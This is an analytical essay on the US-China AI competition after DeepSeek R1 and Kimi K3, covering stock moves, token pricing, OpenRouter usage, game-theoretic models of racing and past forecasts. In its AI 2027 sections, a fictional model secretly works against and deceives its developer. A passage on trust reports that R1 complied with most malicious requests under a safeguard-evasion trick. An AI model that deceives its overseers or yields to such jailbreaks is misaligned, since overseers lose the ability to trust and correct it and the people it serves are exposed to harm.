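Taboga compares the R1 sell-off with the one that accompanied Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table shows the percentage change in price from the first day's close to the last day's close.

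| | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1 |

The American market overall fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets the first episode as news about how much compute AI needs. If DeepSeek could train and run a model like o1 for a small fraction of the usual cost, developers might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

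Kimi K3 gave investors no such reason to sell Nvidia. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and only $640 with Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker model from xAI. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that K3 needed racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to run well, at $4 million to $6 million per rack.

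In Taboga's view, K3 added another supplier of near-frontier models at near-frontier prices, which threatened Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax because they had little else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent develop models too, but they have large businesses in other fields, and their shares barely moved. Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation, attributing the share declines to worries about unstable prices and how long any Chinese company could keep the domestic lead, according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026).

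Taboga does not claim that either release caused the price changes. Both periods were in an earnings season. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Other news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures don't set an upper limit on the releases' effect.

K3 may not explain all of Zhipu's fall. FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution* reports that a lock-up ended on 8 July, a week before K3, freeing some early investors to sell and tripling the number of tradable shares. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot launches Kimi K3, world's largest open-weight AI model* dates the launch to Friday 17 July and reports that Zhipu dropped 27.7 percent in response. If that was the closing figure, a two-day loss of 35.1 percent means Zhipu had already lost about 10 percent on the Thursday, probably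 before most investors in Hong Kong had heard of K3.

Taboga also has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu or MiniMax, so it is unknown whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Comparing Nvidia's two losses gives better evidence for the compute reading, because the company is the same in both periods.

The first sell-off came on Monday 27 January, a month after DeepSeek published V3's training cost and a week after it released R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) takes the same day as the peak of mainstream attention to R1. Early usage figures and outside analyses had come out in the meantime, but the central facts had already been public for at least a week. Share prices that day reflected what investors had come to believe about chip demand. They don't show whether those investors were right or which country had the better strategy.

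### Nvidia's sales and the Jevons paradox

Nvidia's revenue grew, even though the investors who sold its shares had expected developers to buy fewer chips if they needed less compute. It rose 86 percent, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same months a year later. For the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year before.

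Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. When an engine needs less coal for the same work, the work becomes cheaper, so people want more of it. If demand grows enough, total coal use rises.

Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the price falls by a factor *k* and the elasticity is *ε*, then

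usage grows by a factor of *k*^*ε*, and spending by a factor of *k*^(*ε* − 1)

When token prices fall, total spending on tokens rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The same is true of total compute use if the price of a token falls in proportion to the compute needed to produce it.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models from different companies, has published figures that fit this pattern. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, customers' use of paid tokens grew 44-fold and their spending 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price must therefore have fallen by a factor of 44 / 7.6 ≈ 5.8. If the lower price explained all the growth, the elasticity would be

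*ε* = ln 44 / ln 5.8 ≈ 2.2

The true figure is probably lower, because OpenRouter was gaining customers anyway and agents use more tokens per task than chatbots do. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They measured how usage responded to day-to-day price changes among companies that run the same open model, and found an elasticity just above 1. Some of that response must come from customers switching between providers, so the elasticity for the whole market would be lower. They concluded that a short-run Jevons effect was unlikely.

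Over a longer period, customers can also build new products or move to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level models fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, because they kept choosing more capable models. Amodei had said developers would respond similarly to cheaper training, by spending the savings on smarter models.

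Nvidia's revenue is strong evidence that demand for chips did not fall, but much weaker evidence that efficiency made it rise. Developers would also have bought more chips if customers had found new uses for better models without a fall in prices, or if the developers were building data centres for customers they hoped to have in 2028. Whatever the cause, investors' prediction that demand would fall was wrong, at least for the 21 months after R1.

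The worry returned in late 2026. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, and in the most recent four weeks token use rose 39 percent but spending did not rise. If elasticity drops below 1 across the market, further price cuts will reduce total customer spending on AI, and with it the money available for chips. Nvidia's sales showed no sign of this by October.

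### Which models people used

OpenRouter is also the main public source on which models people choose. Taboga estimated weekly traffic there for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four leading American labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
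| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs lost most of their share even though their own traffic grew almost fortyfold, because traffic to all other models together grew more than 200-fold. Both measures are needed to judge how competition affected the leaders, since share alone would suggest that they were collapsing and volume alone would suggest that they were unharmed.

The middle row shows that the American labs' share had hardly changed a year after R1's release. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But Demirer and colleagues report that the share of open models on OpenRouter rose in the first half of that year and had fallen back to 25 percent by December. The lasting shift came in 2026, with later and cheaper models.

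In the week ending 22 November 2026, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One small DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, accounted for 65 trillion. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion.

These shares cover only part of the market. OpenRouter's data leave out requests that customers send directly to a developer or through a cloud company, consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and models that companies run on their own machines. The service is also fairly small. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimated its annual revenue at $140 million in July 2026. Since it charges customers a fee of about 5.5 percent, that implies roughly $2.5 billion a year passed through it.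 Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on this kind of access had already reached $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025.

People use a routing service like OpenRouter to compare models and switch easily, so they are likely to care more about price than most buyers. Measured use of Chinese models by American businesses can therefore depend heavily on which customers are counted. In July 2026 Chinese models processed a record 58 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, as 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reported. But among American businesses that manage their spending through the company Ramp, only 3.6 percent used any open or Chinese model, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. The first figure counts tokens and the second counts businesses, so a few heavy users could account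 for part of the difference. Ramp's figure may also miss companies that use a Chinese model through someone else's software.

Token counts are also a poor guide to income. OpenRouter customers spend more on writing and changing software than on any other kind of task. 陈 (2026) reported in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of that spending in November 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent. Chinese developers had most of the traffic, but many customers still paid more for an American model when the work was most valuable.

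### What customers pay for besides the model

Taboga explains this with complementary assets, the other things a company needs to make money from a model. Publishing a model's weights does not give a competitor these assets, which include the software that connects the model to a customer's files and tools, the chips to serve millions of people, a large base of existing users, and contracts that make someone responsible when things go wrong.

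Within days of K3's release, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. The model was also slow, generating about 33 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5.

Trust is another obstacle. Banks, hospitals and governments need to know where their data go, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. A company can avoid sending data to China by running the open weights on its own servers, but the model will still have the same weaknesses. CAISI found that when it used a common trick to get around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI has a stake in such comparisons, but the gap is very large.

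The leaders also benefit from customers' habits. In any given month, more than half of the companies that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their requests to one. In 2025 open models cost about 87 percent less than closed ones with the same test scores, yet most of the traffic on OpenRouter still went to closed models.

Customers may have paid some of that premium simply because the American models were better. Demirer and colleagues point out that test scores may miss differences in ability, and V4 Pro's weaker results on CAISI's unpublished tests suggest that they do. Customers' willingness to pay more for American models is therefore not always evidence of complementary assets.

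A company whose models lead by only a few months can hold its commercial position for much longer. Customers who have built a model into their work have little reason to switch every time a rival catches up, especially if their supplier will soon release something better. The followers on OpenRouter have been less secure, because customers who come for a low price can leave when a rival charges less. The phone maker Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of all traffic within a year of releasing its first model, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). By late November, however, the four most-used models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent.

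The leaders' protection has limits, because customers will switch if the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Among Ramp's customers, the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, as suppliers cut prices and businesses chose smaller models. Anthropic was still charging nearly twice as much as OpenAI, but Ramp's chief economist thought Anthropic's advantage was "wearing down". Few of these businesses used Chinese models, so most of that pressure came from other American ones.

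Taboga compares the situation to the spread of free software in the 1990s. Microsoft first treated the free operating system Linux as a threat, then made money by running it for customers in its data centres. American AI companies have begun to do something similar by publishing open models of their own, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron. The comparison is imperfect because volunteers can help write an operating system but can't pay for a large training run. Microsoft's approach would also do little to help a company that sells only the part that becomes free. OpenAI and Anthropic are safer than Zhipu to the extent that their customers are paying for more than the model.

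## What the episode implied about racing

Customers' habits can protect a company's income after rivals match its models. Governments wanted a lead for other reasons, mainly military strength and influence. After R1, commentators who agreed that Chinese companies were only months behind still disagreed about whether the United States should race.

### A thin lead as a reason for more speed

The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment*, published in the week of the stock market fall, concluded that "the real race has only just begun" and that no laboratory could maintain a technological advantage for long. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can keep an advantage, an American effort to race ahead would produce only another temporary one.

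In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan rejected the comparison with Sputnik because DeepSeek still depended on American chips and AI competition is a long series of improvements rather than a single feat. But he wanted the United States to "double down" on AI infrastructure so that the next Chinese breakthrough would not be a real Sputnik moment.

The American Mind's *America Is Winning the AI Race*, an essay published by the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, made the most direct case for speed. It put the American share of the world's computing power at 75 percent and China's at 15, but still held that "the only safe margin is a widening one". Its best argument is that China hides much of what its companies are doing, so the United States could be wrong about the size of its lead, and a larger lead would protect it against a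 surprise. But extra effort enlarges the lead only if it widens the gap faster than imitation closes it, and the essay offers no evidence that it does.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) made racing official policy. In the introduction, the White House wrote that the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race." Much of the plan is about making American AI widely used. It identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck and proposes exporting American chips, models and standards to allies as a package. The advantages of wide use could outlast a lead of a few months. A passage on security also treats the dangers of American models as a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future", so the White House apparently expected rivals to catch up with any given model quickly.

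This strengthens the plan's case for racing because the case depends partly on who supplies the world's AI, so rapid copying of models would not refute it. It also weakens the case, because exporting chips and getting hospitals to use AI don't require developers to train more powerful models faster or with fewer rules.

### If leads vanish in months

Goldstein and Salib, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, drew the opposite conclusion from R1. They imagine a 10-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably race, but two runners who start level should call it off. They argue that two countries that are level in AI and afraid of being dominated should likewise cooperate, perhaps through a joint laboratory that gives both the most powerful systems at the same time.

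The example works because the runners can cancel the race and each can see whether the other has stopped. Countries would have to verify that their rivals had stopped. Goldstein and Salib point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and argue that the largest AI projects are too big to hide. R1 complicates their argument, since DeepSeek trained it from V3 on only 512 chips. They reply that the same methods would produce far better models on a huge cluster, and that only the best models need monitoring.

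They also consider a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. A 5 percent advantage might bring 5 percent more of the world's income, and a 10 percent advantage 20 percent more. They argue that even then, evenly matched countries have the least to gain from the next step, and the rival can cancel that gain by investing as much. The argument is weaker if a small lead makes the next step easier as well as more valuable. Then the first step is worth taking for the later steps it helps with, unless the rival can match the investment, which China's shortage of chips makes doubtful.

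Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that racing may even shorten a lead. Their main example is o1, whose release showed competitors what to aim for. Like the Gillis, the two law professors attribute longer leads, such as those in stealth aircraft, to factories and tacit knowledge. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, like a lead in any major industry, but is no reason for governments to stop weighing costs and benefits as they ordinarily do when writing rules.

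The DeepSeek example is a stronger argument against racing to release models than against racing to develop them. Competitors learned from o1 because OpenAI put it on sale. A company that kept its best model for internal use would reveal much less, though spies and departing employees could still take some of its methods elsewhere.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules cause serious delay, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. On the first condition, Abiri cites the best American model's lead in Arena's votes, which fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on a general knowledge test fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. These percentage gaps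 probably exaggerate the convergence, but lags measured in months also suggest that no single American model stayed ahead for long.

Abiri's evidence on delay is mixed. China has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, so American companies are not the only ones that face rules. One assessment reportedly held back a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for about six months. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates too, but it also suggests that a badly designed rule can delay a company by as much as the whole American lead. To show that good rules can save time, Abiri cites a British scheme that cut the wait for approval of new financial products by 40 percent. Approving a payment app is very different from testing a frontier model, so this is weak evidence about how much AI rules would delay companies.

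Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, made a similar point. He expected Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A lead would then matter only if it were immediately decisive. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the article, adds that being first to the atomic bomb clearly mattered in the Second World War, but the order in which countries got it mattered less in the Cold War.

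### Short leads in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of how a few months could be decisive is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier argument about gradual progress and decisive advantage appears above, co-wrote it. *AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

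AI 2027 describes a scenario in which, in mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain and China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research. In early 2026, its models help it make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as its staff could alone. This multiplier rises to 3 by January 2027 and 10 by June. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier is then 25 and DeepCent's is 10.

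At a multiplier of 25, two months of research produces as much algorithmic progress as

2 × 25 = 50 months

of work by people alone, or just over four years. With each further month, OpenBrain gains 25 months of ordinary progress and DeepCent gains 10, so the gap grows by 15. Overall progress speeds up less than this, because AI does not make chips arrive any sooner. The authors estimate that a tenfold speed-up in algorithms produces only about a fivefold speed-up in total.

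In the scenario, each month of lead becomes more valuable, as in Kokotajlo's earlier argument. This would be true even if DeepCent repeated every step exactly two months later. The lead also grows, but only because DeepCent's research speeds up less than OpenBrain's. The main reason for this difference is that DeepCent has half as much compute.

The AI Futures Project did not conclude from R1 that leads were already tiny. R1 appeared only about a month after the full version of o1, but the group argued in a note that the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a model of R1's quality for some months. The date a company first has a model internally is the right one to use for a theory about AI that speeds up research inside the company.

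Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect returns to diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader while its rivals start the same process. Mateusz is also sceptical, because nobody knows what conditions self-improvement requires or where it would stop. These are good reasons for uncertainty, but they don't rule out a brief period in which a lead of a few months matters a great deal.

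Even if *AI 2027* is right about the value of a short lead, its scenario is a weak argument for racing. By September 2027, OpenBrain's best model is secretly working against the company. *AI 2027* has one ending in which the race continues and another in which OpenBrain slows down, and it treats slowing down as the better choice. In the scenario, the same feedback that makes the lead so valuable also makes the AI harder to control.

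### When racing pays

A small example shows how the answer depends on both the lead and the risk. Suppose that racing gives a country *L* extra months of lead, each worth 1 unit, and adds *r* to the probability of a disaster that would cost 500 units. The value of racing is then

*V* = *L* − 500*r*

With an added risk of 1 percent, the expected loss is 5 units, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds more than five months. With an added risk of 2 percent, it has to add more than ten months.

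If leads compound, the benefit grows faster than *L*. Suppose that each extra month is worth 50 percent more than the one before. The total benefit of *L* months is then (1.5^*L* − 1) / 0.5, and the value of racing changes as follows:

| Extra lead | Constant value, 1% risk | Constant value, 2% risk | Compounding value, 1% risk | Compounding value, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −4 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
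| 4 months | −1 | −6 | +3.1 | −1.9 |
| 6 months | +1 | −4 | +15.8 | +10.8 |
| 12 months | +7 | +2 | +252.5 | +247.5 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the lag can disagree about racing. Four extra months are worth the smaller risk only if leads compound. The size of the disaster matters just as much. Someone who fears human extinction might count the loss as 50,000 units instead of 500, in which case even a year of compounding lead would not justify an added risk of 1 percent.

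So far the rival has done nothing. Now suppose that it can race too, that a disaster would hurt both countries equally, and that each country's racing adds 1 percent to the risk. With the constant value and six months at stake, a country that races alone gets 6 − 5 = +1. If both race, their efforts cancel out and each bears the doubled risk, for −10. A country that holds back while its rival races loses six months and still bears the rival's risk, for −11. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up at −10, when they would have had 0 if neither had raced.

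When the lead at stake is four months, a country that races alone gets a payoff of −1. If its rival races, it gets −10 by racing too and −9 by holding back. Neither country should therefore race, even if it expects the other to. Restraint makes sense without a treaty when leads are short and don't compound, but longer or compounding leads keep both countries racing unless they have an enforceable agreement. Mateusz makes a related distinction between what the United States could gain from an AI project in isolation and what it would gain after China reacted.

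### Evidence from 2026 on whether leads compound

Arbel and Tokson therefore disagree with *AI 2027* largely about whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether it does so more for the leader. By late 2026 there was some evidence on the first question.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers.

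A success rate is not a speed-up. As a rough guide, if agents did a share *s* of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. With *s* at 46 percent, that is about 1.9. The true effect could be smaller, because the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and people have to check the results and wait for experiments. It could also be larger if agents let researchers try ideas they would otherwise have skipped. Reaching the tenfold speed-up of *AI 2027* by this route would require agents to take over 90 percent of the work.

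The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates a leading company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts slightly again in the middle of the year. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. They relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The same group wrote the scenario, so its forecasts do not independently support it, but OpenAI's figures point in the same direction.

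Evidence that AI helps a leader do research doesn't show that its lead compounds, because followers can use AI too. The most plausible reason they would benefit less is that they have less compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company with few chips would struggle to give its staff that much, even if its model were equally good.

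As of December 2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research, but nobody had shown that this was lengthening the American lead. If it were, the lag should have grown through 2026. On Epoch's index, the lag moved between about five and nine months from April to August without a clear trend. However, the index leaves out models that companies keep for themselves, where compounding would probably appear first.

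### A thin lead and the time to slow down

People on both sides of that dispute worry that a developer with a close rival will feel unable to stop and fix a dangerous model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its best model is deceiving the company and asks to stop using it. The executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and "DeepCent is just two months behind". Arbel and Tokson, who think the race is largely an illusion, expect the same pressure to make companies test their models less thoroughly. They add that a supposed race gives an excuse to companies that never cared much about safety.

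Some officials openly accept trading safety for speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, who argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

A lead can give a company time to test its models. A company that is seven months ahead could spend three of them on testing and still be in front. With a lead of about two months, which is what R1's score implied, the same tests would put it behind. But the effect of a pause also depends on how the rival got so close. If American agencies are right that copying is the core of several Chinese companies' strategy, those companies would have to wait for new American models to copy, and the United States would lose less by pausing than the short lag suggests.

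People who share this worry propose different remedies. Those who want a wider lead could try to protect it with chip controls and better security, then use some of the extra time for safety work. This works only if the leader actually stops to use that time. Goldstein and Salib would remove the pressure to race by having both countries develop the most advanced AI together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal from the *AI 2027* team to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

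### What governments and companies did after R1

R1 may have caused more racing without showing that racing benefits those who do it. We would need evidence that R1 changed people's decisions to establish that it caused more racing, and evidence about what those decisions achieved to establish that racing was beneficial.

Several of the main American decisions came too early for the DeepSeek shock to have caused them. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. He ordered the Action Plan on 23 January, four days before the stock market fell. A privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme was also announced days before the fall, as Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune.

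Trump then called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", though Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025) reported that he also saw a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive". On the same day his AI adviser, David Sacks, defended Trump's decision to revoke the earlier order, writing that R1 showed it had been right.

*DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty*, a note from the law firm Mintz dated 30 January 2025, gives a more measured account, in which DeepSeek added urgency to a plan the government was already working on and brought calls from lawmakers and technology companies for tighter chip controls. The finished plan does not mention DeepSeek. Its support for American open-weight models and its order to test Chinese models for censorship would both make sense as responses to R1, but the White House did not explain them that way.

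The idea of an AI race also predates R1. Mateusz dates its rise to 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, and by then R1 was a useful example for people making this argument.

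China's response is harder to trace, because its leaders deliberate in private. Abiri describes a Politburo meeting in April 2025, three months after R1, at which President Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology, urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. But Xi had already told a similar meeting in 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in AI. The Financial Times reported a more direct link, that officials encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's chips, though they were trying to reduce dependence on American suppliers as much as to move faster.

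Among the laboratories, Meta showed the clearest sign of a reaction. It reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built its models, which was imitation by an American company that had fallen behind. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies were also asking for light regulation, so these statements are better evidence of how useful the race had become as an argument than of how the companies reacted to R1.

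By late 2026 OpenAI was also proposing restraint. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and laboratories would show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

R1 probably made racing somewhat more urgent and much easier to defend, but the main American policies were already under way when it was released. To show that racing is worthwhile, someone would have to estimate how many months the extra speed added to the US lead, what the United States gained in those months, and how much risk the extra speed created. None of the governments or companies that cited R1 as a reason to go faster has published such an estimate.

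## Predictions by community and how they fared

Many people published estimates of the American lead, some well before R1, though nobody has published an estimate of what racing gained. A forecaster could correctly predict that the United States would stay ahead but misjudge the size of its lead by two years, or get the size right and the cause wrong. It is therefore fairer to score four things separately: the size of the lead, whether it persisted, what caused it, and what it meant for strategy.

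On Epoch AI's index, R1 was two to four months behind the frontier, and the leading Chinese models of 2026 were about five to nine months behind. Forecasts made before R1 deserve more credit than those made after it, when forecasters knew how close DeepSeek had come.

### Industry

In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by an unnamed Google researcher in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). The memo's author predicted that open-source models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its approach. The evidence was what had happened in the two months since the weights of Meta's model LLaMA leaked. Volunteers had got the model running on a laptop, and a group of universities had spent $300 turning it into a chatbot called Vicuna, using ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the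 memo, as did other researchers they had asked.

Many of these projects used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model without retraining all of its weights. Directly changing a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights means learning about 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA, a developer can instead learn two tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, for a total of 65,536 numbers, and multiply them to get the change. The memo's author concluded that many people making cheap improvements to small models would outpace a few companies training giant ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

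This implied that free models would be close to the best closed ones by early 2025, and R1 was. But DeepSeek reached that level by training a 671-billion-parameter model from scratch, which the memo's author had called the hard path. Kimi K3 is about four times as large. The small models distilled from R1 fit the memo better, at least in mathematics. Open models had still not eclipsed OpenAI's by 2026, and customers kept paying for closed ones.

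OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to make the opposite mistake in June 2023. At an event in New Delhi, a former head of Google India asked him whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products use. According to DailyAI, Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was a start-up's job to try anyway. The head of the Indian company Tech Mahindra replied "challenge accepted", as Dixit (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*.

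Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek the following month. If Altman meant that no newcomer could compete with OpenAI, R1 proved him wrong. On 5 February 2025, 16 days after R1's release, Altman said that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context, and that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks* says the original remark was about small teams with limited budgets. DeepSeek had more resources than that, since its parent company already had 10,000 A100 chips. Altman has so far been right on this narrower reading.

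Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Gardels in May 2024 that China was about two years behind, in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. The same year he put the American lead at two or three years, which he called "an eternity", according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. With a constant two-year gap, the best Chinese model of January 2025 would have only matched the best American model of January 2023, before GPT-4's release. But a Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index in May 2024, the month of the interview and 14 months after GPT-4's release, so Schmidt's estimates were 10 to 22 months too high.

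His explanation of the lag was better than his estimate of it. He called the chip controls a "cost tax" because Chinese companies could make up for slower chips by buying more of them. He expected the controls to delay China but not stop it, which is close to what the evidence on chips suggests.

Schmidt changed his mind two months before R1. On 18 November 2024, he said at Harvard that the United States was falling behind (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He thought that restricting hardware had "worked for a while" but that Chinese firms now had powerful chips of their own. He overcorrected, since no Chinese model has led Epoch's index and DeepSeek trained both R1 and, almost certainly, V4 on Nvidia's chips. Still, Schmidt was more willing than most forecasters to admit an error. In an undated Bloomberg interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said "I'm now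 wrong" about his earlier belief that China was two to two and a half years behind.

Schmidt remained as convinced as before that the lead mattered. At Harvard he argued that the first country to build AI as capable as people would gain a profound advantage, because a lead of even a few months "can get amplified". He had earlier called a lead of years an eternity, and now thought months could be enough. R1 could not have changed his conclusion about strategy, because that conclusion already did not depend on the size of the gap.

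The *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey of the field, contained the most precise forecast. In October 2024 its authors predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it across a range of reasoning tests. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives the scores that DeepSeek published for R1 three months later:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
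| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2 | 48.9 |

These margins are tiny. A year's AIME has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so R1 was ahead by about a fifth of one problem. CAISI later tested R1 on the software tasks with its own set-up and measured only 25.4 percent, and o1 scored higher on Epoch's broader index. So R1 met the prediction narrowly at best. But Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking passed o1 on Epoch's index in July 2025, so the prediction was right within a year.

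The same group also predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take the top place on a major general leaderboard. The prediction excluded wins on narrow tasks and required the result to survive routine updates. By mid-2026 several Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's overall ranking, but none had taken and held first place. Kimi K3 then tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, which was very close but not a clear win.

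### China and international relations specialists

Toner, Xiao and Ding (June 2023) argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that China trailed in language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. Toner and her co-authors wanted to show that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead to China.

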